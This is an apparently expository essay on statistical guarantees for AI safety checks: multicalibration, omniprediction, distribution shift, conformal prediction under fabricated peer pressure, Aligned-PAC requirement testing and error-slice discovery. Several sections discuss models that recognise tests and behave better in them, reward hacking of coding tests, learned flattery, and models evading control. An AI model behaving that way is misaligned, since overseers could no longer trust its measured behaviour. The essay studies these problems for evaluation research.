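The check that decides which responses are permitted applies a cut-off to a probability, and the right cut-off depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A medical service and a fiction-writing tool might use the same predictor with very different cut-offs, and both may later attract users unlike the ones whose conversations supplied the labels. Collecting new labels for every change would be expensive. A multicalibrated predictor sometimes makes that unnecessary, because the same scores can serve many objectives and stay right on average in many new populations. But the guarantee for new populations assumes that the same kind of case keeps the same chance of going wrong, which can easily be false with language models.

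### One predictor for many costs

Let $y$ be 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, so that the score $f(x)$ is now a probability of harm. Suppose that wrongly releasing a response costs $r$ times as much as wrongly withholding one. If the chance of harm is $p$, releasing has an expected cost of $rp$ and withholding has an expected cost of $1-p$. Releasing is cheaper when

$$p < \frac{1}{1+r},$$

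which is 0.1 when $r$ is 9 and 0.01 when $r$ is 99. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use the same arithmetic for umbrellas. Someone who loses 0.9 by getting wet and 0.1 by carrying an umbrella for nothing should carry one whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1.

If the predictor is calibrated, this rule is the best possible using the scores alone. But the scores may contain very little information. If 5% of all responses are harmful, a predictor that gives every response a score of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated. At 9 to 1 the rule then releases everything, and at 99 to 1 it withholds everything.

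Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, set a higher standard. An *omnipredictor* must lead to decisions about as good as those of the best rule in a chosen class, whichever costs apply. Write $\ell(y,t)$ for the loss from taking action $t$ when the label is $y$, and $C$ for the class of rival rules, each of which picks an action $c(x)$ for every case. The predictor is an omnipredictor for a set of losses, with slack $\delta$, if every loss in the set satisfies

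$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,\,k_\ell(f(x)))\big] \le \min_{c\in C}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,\,c(x))\big]+\delta, \qquad k_\ell(p)=\arg\min_t\; p\,\ell(1,t)+(1-p)\,\ell(0,t).$$

The decision rule $k_\ell$ treats the score as the true probability and needs no further data. The competitor can differ for each loss, so one set of scores has to perform as well as all of them.

A classifier trained for one weighting of mistakes can't always be adapted to another. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, each case has two features between 0.1 and 1, and its label is 1 with probability $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best rule predicts 1 when $x_1 > x_2$. If missing a positive case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule predicts 1 when $9x_1 > x_2$. The two boundaries have different slopes, so the predictions of a classifier trained for the first weighting can't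 be converted into those needed for the second. An omnipredictor for a class that contains only the two features comes close to the lowest possible loss for every weighting.

### Why multicalibration is enough

If a predictor is multicalibrated, no rule in the class can improve on decisions based on its score alone. For example, if 1,000 responses have a score of 0.05, 50 of them are harmful. Another rule might withhold the 200 that mention a medicine and release the rest. If the predictor is multicalibrated on that group, 10 of the 200 are harmful. When releasing a harmful response counts as 9 times as bad as withholding a harmless one, withholding all 200 avoids a loss of 90 but adds a loss of 190. It is therefore better to release them, which is also the decision based on the score. Withholding them would be better only if more than 20 were harmful, and then the predictor would not be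 calibrated on the group.

The general proof also covers actions on a continuous scale, such as the strength of a warning. It handles one score $v$ at a time.

1. A rival rule may take many different actions on the cases that score $v$. Replace its actions on the cases with label 1 by their average, and do the same for label 0. If the loss is a convex function of the action, this can only lower the rival's loss.
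2. Multicalibration means that the rival's actions are almost uncorrelated with the labels among these cases, so the two averages are nearly equal. The rival now does no better than a single fixed action.
3. A share $v$ of these cases have label 1, and the best fixed action for such a set is $k_\ell(v)$, which is the action that the decision rule takes.

The guarantee extends to weighted sums of a few rules in the class. Gopalan and colleagues show that it can fail for non-convex losses and for rules that apply a cut-off to a function in the class.

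*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later proof that needs only calibrated multiaccuracy and also covers non-convex losses. The proof uses the simulated labels described earlier, which are drawn with the predictor's probabilities. No rival does better than the decision rule on simulated labels, because the predictor's scores are the true probabilities of those labels. Calibration keeps the rule's loss nearly the same on the real labels. Multiaccuracy does this for the rival's loss, provided that the class includes the difference $\ell(1,c(x))-\ell(0,c(x))$, which depends on both the loss and the rival. With only two actions, releasing and withholding, that difference takes only two values, so the guarantee holds for every cost ratio if the predictor is multiaccurate on both the set of responses the rival releases and the whole population.

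The permitted excess cost still grows with the cost ratio, because the difference of losses changes by $r+1$ between releasing and withholding. If the relevant calibration and multiaccuracy errors are both 0.001 and wrongly withholding one response costs 1, the decisions can cost up to 0.02 more per response than the best rival's at a cost ratio of 9 to 1, and up to 0.2 more at 99 to 1. Withholding everything never costs more than 1 per response, so 0.2 is a large allowance. Coarse scores make the problem worse, because on a grid with a spacing of 0.05, the only score below 0.01 is 0.

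An omnipredictor's scores can lead to good decisions and still be inaccurate. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves that their average can be off by 0.25. Suppose half of all responses are harmful, in a pattern that no rule in the class can detect. A predictor that gives every response a score of 0.5 is then an omnipredictor. Moving some scores towards the truth can only improve the decisions, so a predictor that gives every harmful response a 1 and leaves the harmless ones at 0.5 is also an omnipredictor. Its average score is 0.75, although only half of the responses are harmful. A developer who shows the scores to users, or adds them up to forecast how many responses will be harmful, still needs calibration.

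Casacuberta and colleagues also prove that the property behind the simulated-label argument, unlike omniprediction itself, requires a form of calibrated multiaccuracy. Most known algorithms rely on that argument, so they may satisfy a stronger condition than good decisions require.

### Many groups as well as many costs

An omnipredictor's decisions are good on average over the population and can still be poor for a small group. Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025), in *Panprediction*, extend the standard to groups. They imagine a hospital where intensive-care doctors, discharge planners and actuaries use the same risk predictions, each for different patients and with a different idea of what counts as a bad mistake. For every loss and every group $g$, with mass $\mu_g$, a *panpredictor* must satisfy

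$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,k_\ell(f(x)))\mid g\big]\le \min_{c\in C}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,c(x))\mid g\big]+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\mu_g}}.$$

The rival can now be the best rule for that group alone. Balakrishnan and colleagues call the groups "tasks", but they all use the same labels. A developer cannot use a panpredictor of harm to check whether a response cites real sources, because nobody labelled the responses for that. The developer also has to choose the groups and rival rules before training, although the loss can be almost any standard one.

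A panpredictor that may randomize needs a number of labelled cases that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. For full multicalibration, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* gives $1/\varepsilon^3$. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, these come to 400 and 8,000 cases, before constants, logarithms and a factor for the richness of the classes. (The two errors are on different scales, so the comparison is rough.)

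The saving comes from a weaker requirement called *step calibration*. For every group, every rule $c$ and all cut-offs $v$ and $u$, it asks that

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\le v,\ c(x)\le u\}\mid g\big]\,\Big|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\mu_g}}.$$

A developer who releases everything below a cut-off needs the scores below it to be right on average, which is what step calibration checks. Overestimates and underestimates at different scores can cancel, so the chance errors at twenty separate scores no longer accumulate. Smoother losses can be approximated by combining steps, so covering more of these losses takes hardly any extra data.

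Balakrishnan and colleagues needed $1/\varepsilon^3$ cases for a predictor that always gives the same case the same score, and they asked whether the gap was unavoidable. Noarov and Roth closed it in June 2026 with a fixed panpredictor that also needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases if every group makes up a reasonable share of the population.

The new bound on the number of labelled cases is still large when some groups are rare. For finite classes, it is about $1/(\varepsilon^2\mu_{\min})$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the mass of the smallest group. In a group of mass 0.01, the permitted excess loss is $10\varepsilon$, so keeping it to 0.05 requires an $\varepsilon$ of 0.005. If no group is smaller, the bound is then about 4 million cases.

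### Reweighting the old population

A change in who uses the system is a different problem from a change in its objective. The usual remedy is *propensity scoring*, which weights the old labelled cases to resemble the new population. Each new population requires its own data and a separate calculation. In 2022, Kim, Kern and colleagues showed in *Universal adaptability* that a single predictor built from the old data can perform about as well, even when the new population isn't known in advance.

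Let $w(x)$ be the share of the new population that has features $x$, divided by the share of the old one. A kind of case that becomes five times as common has a $w$ of 5. If every kind of case keeps the same rate of positive labels, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f(x)-y]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[w(x)\,(f(x)-y)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the quantity that multiaccuracy keeps small, with $w$ in place of the group function. So if $w$ belongs to the class, the average score in the new population will be nearly right without any new labels. *HappyMap* (2023) notes that multiaccuracy is enough for this, without full multicalibration.

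In the earlier dosage example, the predictor gives every response a safety score of 0.9, but only 40% of the dosage answers are safe, compared with 95.6% of the rest. Suppose dosage questions grow from a tenth of the traffic to half. The share of safe responses falls to 67.8%, but the predictor's average stays at 0.9. If the predictor had the right average in both groups, its overall average would fall to 0.678 without any adjustment.

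Here $w$ is 5 for dosage answers and 0.56 for the rest, which is the same as 0.56 for every answer plus an extra 4.44 for dosage answers. If the predictor's multiaccuracy error is at most 0.01 on the dosage group and on the whole population, its average error after the change is at most $0.56\times0.01+4.44\times0.01$, or 0.05.

A correct average does not make individual scores useful. The predictor for the four kinds of response A, B, C and D was perfectly multiaccurate, although its scores carried no information about safety. In a new population of only A, C and D in equal shares, its average score would equal the true share of safe responses, two thirds. Yet every response it scored 0 would be safe, and half of those it scored 1 would be unsafe.

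Keeping a predictor calibrated within groups on the new population requires a richer class. Ye and Li (2026) prove in *Multicalibration Boosting* that the class is rich enough if it contains the product of each possible reweighting with each group. They also cite two earlier studies, one of them their own, in which multicalibrated predictors did as well as propensity scoring and often better.

### Changes that the class does not cover

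Nobody can confirm that $w$ is in the class before seeing the new population, but the error grows only slightly if $w$ is close to a function in the class. Suppose some function $h$ in the class differs from $w$ by $\eta$ on average over the old population. Since $|f(x)-y|$ is at most 1, the average error in the new population is at most $\tau+\eta$, where $\tau$ is the multiaccuracy error for $h$. Ye and Li prove a more general version of this bound.

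Even an ordinary change in traffic can correspond to a reweighting well outside a class. In an earlier example, a score of 0.7 for every response was perfectly multicalibrated on medical responses, Spanish responses and all responses, although the true rate was 0.5 for responses that were both medical and Spanish or neither, and 0.9 for responses that were only one of the two. If medical responses and Spanish responses each grow from 50% to 80% of the traffic, independently of each other, medical responses in Spanish make up 64% of the total, and the share of safe responses falls to 62.8% while the predicted share stays at 70%. The reweighting for this change multiplies a factor for subject by a factor for language, so a class without combinations of the two cannot express it.

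Unrecorded features cause the same problem. In simulations by Ye and Li, outcomes depended partly on gender and ethnicity, but the audit could not use those columns. Even flexible decision trees barely reduced the bias within gender and ethnic groups, because the other columns did not predict who belonged to them. A change in the mix of gender or ethnicity would have shifted the average error, and auditing on the recorded columns could not have prevented it.

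The reweighting also has to be bounded. If a group of mass $\mu$ grows until it is the whole population, $w$ is $1/\mu$ for its members, and the bound on the average error becomes $\tau/\mu$. If $\tau$ is 0.01, the bound is 0.1 for a group that used to be a tenth of the population, but 1 for a group that used to be a hundredth, which is no guarantee.

A group that never appears in the old population gets no guarantee, whatever algorithm the developer uses. Suppose two predictors agree on every case in the old population, but one gives every member of the new group a score of 0 and the other gives them all a score of 1. No audit on old data can tell the two apart, even with unlimited labels. But whatever the group's true rate is, at least one of the predictors is off by 0.5 or more. If the group makes up a fifth of the new traffic, this error alone can shift the overall average by 0.1. A developer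 whose labels leave out enterprise customers, as OpenAI's main forecasts did, has this problem for any kind of request that only those customers make.

A developer can look for this problem using unlabelled prompts, by training a classifier on equal numbers of old and new prompts to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a prompt a probability $q$ of being new, the estimated $w$ for that prompt is $q/(1-q)$, so a probability of 0.99 means a $w$ of 99. If many new prompts have a $w$ that high, the developer needs to label some of them.

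### When the same prompt becomes riskier

Statisticians call a change in the mix of cases *covariate shift*, and a change in the chance of a positive label for the same features *concept shift*. Reweighting cannot help with concept shift. If the prompts are the same as before, $w$ is 1 everywhere, and the formula for the new population predicts no extra error, however much the behaviour has changed.

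*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends multicalibration to populations where the relationship between features and labels may change, using groups that depend on the label as well as the features. The class of groups must contain the ratio of new to old joint frequencies of features and labels for every new population considered. Under this condition, the paper proves that adjusting a multicalibrated predictor's scores would hardly improve it in any of these populations.

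That condition is demanding because somebody has to anticipate how the labels could change. The class of groups cannot be too rich either, because if one group consisted of all harmful responses, the predictor would have to recognise every one of them. It is often more practical to look for a missing variable, a common cause of concept shift according to the same work. If the developer records that variable, the change in labels becomes a change in the mix of cases, which reweighting can handle as long as the labelled data include enough cases of each kind.

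### Pressure in the conversation

What other speakers say can be such a missing variable. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) tested whether a guarantee set up on models that answer alone still holds when the models see other answers first. It used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. Each model answered a question alone, then saw it again after a fabricated six-turn conversation in which other "models" gave their answers. In one turn, for example, "Mary" says she thinks the answer is B.

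The guarantee came from conformal prediction. The system keeps every answer whose probability, according to the model, is above a cut-off, which is chosen so that the kept answers include the correct one 90% of the time. Hu and Su set the cut-off on answers given alone and averaged the results over 2,000 random splits of the data.

Without pressure, the sets contained the correct answer 90.0% of the time. This fell to 73.9% when all the invented peers agreed on a wrong answer, and rose to about 94% when they disagreed or all gave the correct answer. Adding a claim of authority to the wrong answers made almost no difference. The questions were the same throughout, so reweighting them would have changed nothing.

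The success rate fell much further on some questions than it did on average. Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor and looked at the tenth of questions where its confidence in the correct answer was only just high enough to keep that answer in the set. Under pressure, the success rate on these questions fell from 87.3% to 47.4%. An attacker could find vulnerable questions without knowing the answers, by first asking all the questions normally and then attacking the 10% on which the system was least confident. The success rate on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%. The overall rate fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%, so someone monitoring it could easily miss the larger drop.

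Some systems act on an answer when the set contains only one, and otherwise refer the question to a person. Hu and Su looked at questions on which pressure had changed the combined predictor's top answer from right to wrong. In 12.1% of these, the set contained only the wrong answer, so the system would have acted on it. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they tested, the figure was 71.4%. Raising the target from 90% to 95% cut the combined predictor's figure to 1.9%. Under pressure, however, the higher target also increased the average set size from 2.4 to 3.3 of the four options and reduced the share of questions the system handled without a person from 9.2% to 2.6%.

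These models are small and old, and the pressure came from invented peers, not from users who insisted on a wrong answer. Hu and Su tested a conformal guarantee rather than a multicalibrated score, but a reliability score fitted to answers the model gave without peers has the same weakness. If $x$ is only the question, pressure changes the relationship between $x$ and the label. If $x$ includes the whole conversation, the labelled data contain no conversations with unanimous wrong peers. In either case, the developer has to collect labels for answers given under pressure, and then add groups such as "another speaker has contradicted the model's first answer".

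### Model updates

An update to the model can make a predictor's scores wrong even if users ask the same things as before. Suppose a new version answers dosage questions safely 80% of the time instead of 40%. A predictor that uses only the prompt will still score those answers 0.4. This score is too cautious, but it would also stay the same if an update made the model worse.

A predictor that reads both the prompt and the response faces an easier problem when the label depends only on the text. A dangerous instruction is equally dangerous whichever version produced it, so the update changes only how often such responses occur. The reweighting can still be enormous. If the new version gives each of a response's 200 words a probability 10% higher than the old one did, $w$ is $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million. The guarantee is then useful only if the predictor's errors depend on a few broad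 features, such as topic and length, whose frequencies have changed much less.

This protection disappears when the predictor relies on clues in the model's behaviour, such as whether its reasoning expresses doubt. An update can change what those clues mean, as the Google training run described earlier did. A developer who uses them needs at least enough new labels after each update to check that the old scores still match the observed rates.

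### Models that recognise tests

If a model can tell a test from real use and behaves better in tests, the labels collected in testing describe the better behaviour. Suppose the model recognises 80% of test conversations as tests. It fails in 1% of the conversations it takes for tests and 10% of the others, so the measured failure rate is 2.8%. If it takes only 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use will be about 9.6%, more than three times the measured rate.

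Reweighting can correct this if the developer can reliably tell from the record, for example from remarks in the model's reasoning, which conversations the model took for tests. The developer can then group conversations on that basis. Those the model did not take for tests would get a weight of 0.95/0.2, or 4.75, and the corrected estimate would be 9.6%. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and training that penalises such remarks could remove them without changing the behaviour.

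If the model recognises every test, the labelled data include no conversations that it takes for real use. Three thousand trials without a failure would then bound the failure rate only for conversations that the model takes for tests. Tests should be harder to recognise if the model replies within real past conversations, as in OpenAI's forecasts, and if the tools and the rest of the simulated environment are also convincing. Labelling a random sample of real traffic avoids the problem, but a developer can do that only after release.

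## Generalising from tested requirements to untested ones

Multicalibration searches a given class of groups for failures. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) instead treat the developer's requirements as a sample and ask whether a model that meets them will also meet untested ones. They call their framework *Aligned-PAC learning*, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of when success on training examples extends to new examples.

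Their main example is a self-driving network that learns by imitating human drivers. Model A predicts a driver's exact path on a wide road slightly better than model B, but it handles rare hazards much worse. Model A can therefore get the better average score and still be far more dangerous.

To prevent this, they split the goal into many requirements. Each has a *loss*, which scores behaviour on a case from 0 (good) to 1 (bad), a distribution of cases to test, and a threshold for the average loss. One requirement might be that at most 5% of answers to dosage questions in Portuguese are dangerous. The requirements themselves come from a larger distribution $\mathcal T$, such as the output of an AI system that writes tests from a description of the intended behaviour. The aim is a model $h$ with a low value of

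$$\Pr_{(\ell,D,\tau)\sim\mathcal T}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(h,x)]>\tau\,\Big],$$

which is the probability that the model violates a randomly drawn requirement. Doing better than one threshold requires cannot make up for missing another. The developer also decides how much weight each subject gets. For example, the 0.05% of ChatGPT messages with signs of suicidal thinking could be the subject of 5% of the requirements.

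### Measuring the gap

Suppose a developer has trained a model on a known set of requirements and wants to know how much worse it does on new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure a violation as the square of the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if the model meets the requirement. The *misalignment gap* is the average violation over all requirements in the distribution, minus the average over the training requirements.

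1. Draw $N$ new requirements, and test the model on $k$ fresh cases for each.
2. Compute the squared excess for each requirement and average the results.
3. Do the same for $N$ random picks from the training requirements, again with fresh cases.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true gap, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$N=\left\lceil\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil,\qquad k=\left\lceil\frac1\varepsilon\right\rceil.$$

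For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and 95% confidence, $N$ is 3,506 and $k$ is 10. That makes 35,060 cases for the new requirements and another 35,060 for the comparison set, or 70,120 in total. These numbers do not depend on the model's size or on how many requirements the distribution can produce.

However, an error of 0.1 is large on this scale. A model that exceeded every threshold by 20 percentage points would have an average squared excess of only 0.04, so the estimate could not reliably distinguish it from a model that met every requirement. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 would take about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million cases. A small gap also doesn't show that a model meets the requirements, because a model that fails the old and new ones equally badly has a gap of zero.

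The number of cases grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$ because squaring a noisy average introduces a bias. Suppose each case is a pass or a fail, and the model's true average loss is 0.5, exactly at the threshold. The model meets the requirement, but a test on ten cases will often come out above 0.5 by chance, and the squared excess will average 0.0125 instead of zero. Testing each requirement on more cases reduces this bias, but testing more requirements does not.

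Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a *multilevel* estimator, which tests most requirements on very few cases and a few requirements on many. It starts with one case for each of a large number of requirements. To estimate how the result would change with two cases each, it tests a smaller set of requirements on two cases and compares the score from both cases together with the average of the scores from each alone. It repeats this comparison with four cases against two, eight against four, and so on, and adds the resulting corrections to the first estimate. The errors in the scores being compared largely cancel, so the corrections shrink quickly and the estimator needs fewer requirements at each further level. The total number of cases grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$, and they prove that no estimator can beat that rate in the worst case.

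With the constants in the proof, this method needs no fewer cases than the simple method at ordinary tolerances. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, it uses about 4 million cases and a million new requirements. It needs fewer cases only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0015, at which point both methods need around 20 billion. A tuned version might do much better.

### Certifying most of the requirements

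A developer often cares more about the share of requirements the model violates, but cannot work this out from the average squared excess. An average of 0.01 could mean that the model fails 1% of the requirements completely, or that its loss exceeds every threshold by 10 percentage points. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore offer a separate test, which the model passes only if its measured loss is within the threshold on every requirement drawn.

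Testing 60 new requirements with 35 cases each takes 2,100 cases. A model that violates more than 10% of requirements by more than 10 percentage points has at most a 5% chance of passing all 60 tests. Thirty-five cases detect a violation of that size at least half the time, so each test has at least a 5% chance (10% × 50%) of detecting such a model. The chance that none of the 60 tests detects it is therefore at most $0.95^{60}$, or 4.6%.

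Like the zero-failure test for a single group, this test rejects many good models. Suppose every requirement allows a failure rate of up to 10%. A model that fails 5% of the time on every requirement has about a 0.2% chance of passing all 60, whereas one that fails 1% of the time has a 97% chance. If the developer retrains a model after it fails, they need to draw new requirements for the next test, because the old ones have influenced the model.

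Multicalibration bounds a predictor's error for every group in the class, although the bound is weak for small groups. This certificate limits only the share of requirements that the model violates badly, so the model can still fail a particular rare group every time. Suppose the distribution contains 1,000 equally likely requirements, and one concerns dosage questions in Spanish. A sample of 60 draws has a 94% chance of missing it. About 6,000 draws would support a certificate strict enough to cover every requirement, but it would be simpler to test all 1,000 directly. If a generator can write an endless variety of requirements, each with a negligible probability, no certificate of this kind covers any particular one.

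On the other hand, the certificate covers the model's own behaviour, whereas multicalibration covers only a predictor's scores.

The certificate also depends on the generator, the person or system that writes the requirements. If the generator never produces a requirement about some kind of request, the certificate gives no information about requests of that kind. Thousands of near-duplicate requirements add little, and a generator that resembles the model being tested may have the same blind spots, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out.

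### Training a model to meet the requirements

Their method for training combines several models, each trained with different weights on the requirements.

1. Give all $n$ training requirements equal weight.
2. Train a model to minimise the weighted average loss.
3. Test it on a fresh case from each requirement. Raise the weights of the requirements on which its loss is furthest above the threshold, and lower the others.
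4. Repeat for $B$ rounds. In use, pick one of the $B$ models at random for each task.

A requirement that the models keep violating gains weight until training has to deal with it. The proof rests on two assumptions. Some single model must meet every requirement with room to spare, by a margin $\gamma$. And training must come within $\xi$ of the lowest possible weighted loss in every round, where $\xi$ is smaller than $\gamma$. If $\rho=\gamma-\xi$, then

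$$B\ge\frac{32\ln((n+1)/\delta)}{\rho^2}$$

rounds are enough for the combination to meet every training requirement with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 1,000 requirements, 95% confidence and a $\rho$ of 0.1, that is about 32,000 rounds, each with its own training run. The guarantee covers the average over the random choice of model, so an individual model may still violate a requirement.

The assumption of a common margin is the harder one to accept for a language model, because requirements to be helpful and to be cautious can conflict, and then no model meets them all. Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a model must train on before its success extends to others. Until that is known, a developer has to rely on testing after training.

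A narrower problem, in which the prompts are new but a single unknown standard of good and bad responses applies throughout, has a cleaner answer. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) consider a learner that has to pick a good response from several written by an existing model. If each response has at least a 20% chance of being good, 15 of them will include a good one at least 95% of the time. Whether the learner can find it depends on the class of possible standards. A set of prompts with two responses each is *shattered* if, for every way of choosing one response per prompt, some standard in the class accepts the chosen responses and rejects the others. The *alignment dimension* is the size of the largest shattered set, and Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible exactly when this dimension is finite.

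Suppose the only open question is how long a response may be before it counts as bad. The dimension is then zero, and the learner needs no data, because picking the shortest response always works if any response is good. If every prompt could have its own unrelated standard, the dimension would be infinite and no amount of data would be enough. The learner can therefore generalise only if the cases people have judged are connected to the new ones, and the same must be true of tested and untested requirements.

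### The cost of agreeing on every objective

Lower bounds by Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, look much less encouraging. In this model of alignment, $N$ agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages about $M$ objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a value between 0 and 1. The agents succeed if, with high probability, every pair of them ends up within $\varepsilon$ of each other on the expected value of every objective. Nayebi proves that in the worst case they must exchange on the order of

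$$M N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, even if they are perfectly rational, honest and have unlimited computing power.

For a moderate number of objectives, this is a small amount of information. With 1,000 objectives, ten agents and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, it comes to about 660,000 bits, ignoring constant factors, which is less than most photograph files. The bound becomes prohibitive only when $M$ is extremely large, for instance if every possible state needs its own objective, since 50 yes/no features give about $10^{15}$ states.

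The growth with $M$ comes from a worst case in which agreement on one objective does not help with the next. The $N^2$ comes from requiring every pair to agree, including pairs of AI systems. Aligned-PAC testing avoids the growth with $M$ because it accepts failure on some requirements and only evaluates a finished model. This is compatible with the first result, which concerns the work needed to get everything right rather than to check that most things are right.

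Nayebi's larger bounds need further assumptions. If each bit shifts beliefs only moderately, and the agents first construct shared starting beliefs in a particular way, the number of bits they must exchange also grows in proportion to the number of states $D$. Another bound applies to agents with limited computing power that learn about one another's beliefs by random sampling. If they disagree only about an event with a probability of about $e^{-D}$, they need on the order of $e^D$ samples, which is $5\times10^{21}$ for 50 states. This is an extreme case of random tests missing rare failures, and the bound does not apply to someone who can test the rare event directly.

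Nayebi's theorems support the claim that uniform sampling of a large state space will leave some rare and harmful states unexamined. This is weaker than Nayebi's conclusion that "reward hacking is globally inevitable" in such spaces, because whether a trained model exploits the unexamined states depends on the model. The theorems do support Nayebi's practical advice to agree on a small set of objectives and aim tests at the parts of the state space where failure would matter most.

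The bound holds even if a language model has already learned a great deal about human values from its training text, because the information still has to reach the model. But developers can then provide most of it with little effort, since they only need to point the model at what it already knows.

### Whether training on more situations is enough

Alignment researchers disagree about how far training examples can guide a model's behaviour in untested situations. Current safety training consists largely of conversations and limited tasks, and developers hope that good behaviour there will carry over when a model has far more power. Some researchers propose adding the decisions that matter most to the training set, such as whether to evade human control or seize power when the opportunity arises. They would also vary incidental details so that the model learns to ignore them.

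Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which the top-left pixel is always red. It could have learned the intended rule, or one that gives the opposite answer whenever that pixel is yellow, since both fit the training data perfectly. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a rule which uses only a few features, and fits enough training examples, will also work on a new population, as long as the features used by either that rule or the true one have the same joint distribution in both populations. Other features may change in any way. If a rule uses at most $k$ of $n$ features, finding the right ones adds a term proportional to $k\log n$ to the number of examples needed, so going from a thousand candidate features to a million only doubles that term.

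Broadening helps because varying the pixel in training exposes the bad rule. In the same way, a model that has only deferred to people when little was at stake might have learned either to always defer or to defer unless the stakes are high. High-stakes examples would show which rule it had learned. But nobody has a good account of which features of a text a large model relies on, so nobody can check that the training set covers them. Dramatic scenarios may also look like tests to the model, which could then learn to behave well only in tests. Supporters of broadening reply that more varied and ordinary settings would make this less likely, but they concede that the size of the effect is uncertain.

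A deeper objection is that good behaviour generalises less readily than capability, even with plenty of data. Training on almost any task makes a model more competent, including a task that the developer has set up wrongly. A model that finds a loophole in a badly written coding test still gets better at coding, but it also learns to exploit loopholes. A model can also usually discover its mistakes in skill later. If it has picked up a bad shortcut in arithmetic, its program will crash or its bridge design will fail a simulation, and it can trace the error. But if graders have taught it to flatter people as well as help them, nothing that happens later will show the flattery to be a mistake, and the model will have no reason to correct itself unless it already wants what its developers intended.

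The best argument for expecting good values to generalise is that, to predict human writing, a model has to learn detailed concepts of honesty, harm and consent. Those concepts should extend to new situations along with the rest of its understanding. Alignment training then only has to tie behaviour to the right concept, not build good values from nothing. This seems plausible when the training examples are correct but too narrow. "Be honest" is a simpler rule than "be honest when someone can check", so if both fit the data, a learner biased towards simple rules will learn the first.

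That preference gives no protection when the grading is wrong. Suppose 10% of the training conversations involve users who want praise, and the graders reward flattery in all of them. A rule that flatters those users fits the data better than honesty does. The rule goes wrong 10% of the time in a population with the same share of such users, and half the time if their share rises to half. Broadening the training data is still worth doing because it remedies narrow data, but it doesn't correct bad grades. More examples from the same graders, however varied, would only teach the rule more thoroughly.

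Developers could test part of this dispute by leaving whole kinds of skill and conduct requirements out of training, then comparing how much worse the model does on the omitted skills and on the omitted conduct. The conduct requirements would need graders who took no part in training, because the original graders would reward the same flattery again.

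## Automated discovery of failing slices

Unlike Aligned-PAC testing, which starts from requirements, *slice discovery* starts from a model's failures and looks for what they have in common. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it wrongly answered Montreal. It also answered that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south, although Paris is slightly further north. Both times, the model placed the colder city further north. If it does this regularly, such questions form a *slice*, a group on which the model does markedly worse than average. A developer who can describe the slice can write more questions of the same kind, measure how often the model fails on them and collect matching training data.

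Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define the task for a trained model $f$ and a set of labelled cases. The aim is to find a function $g$ that picks out cases where the average loss is higher than usual by some margin $\epsilon$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\mid g(x,y)=1\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]+\epsilon,$$

and that are as *coherent* as possible, so that a person can recognise them as one kind of case. The cases must be ones the model did not train on, because a large model gets nearly all of its training examples right.

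Here $g$ may depend on the true label $y$, unlike a group in multicalibration. A slice such as "toxic comments that the classifier passes because they praise minorities" is useful to someone choosing new training data, but a live filter can't use it because the true labels aren't available when the filter runs.

### Error against coherence

Either aim is easy to achieve alone. The set of all failures has an error rate of 100% but usually no common theme. The set of all prompts in Portuguese is coherent, but its error rate may be no higher than average. A multicalibration audit avoids this conflict because a patch works even if nobody can describe the group.

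The oldest methods search attributes that are already recorded, so the slices they find are automatically coherent. Slice Finder, which Yeounoh Chung and colleagues introduced in 2018, tries single conditions such as "country is Portugal" first, and adds more only where the simpler ones do not isolate a problem. Every slice it finds comes with a description. However, as Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) point out in *BEHAVIORBOX*, the relevant attributes have to be in the data, and photographs and prompts rarely come with them.

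Later methods look for slices among embeddings. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main ones. George (2020) compresses a model's internal representations to two dimensions and clusters the cases within each class. Spotlight (2022) looks for a dense region where the loss is high. Domino (2022) uses CLIP to embed images and texts in the same space. Domino then groups images that look similar and that the classifier gets wrong in similar ways, and retrieves a nearby text to describe each group. In all of these methods, coherence means only that the embeddings lie close together.

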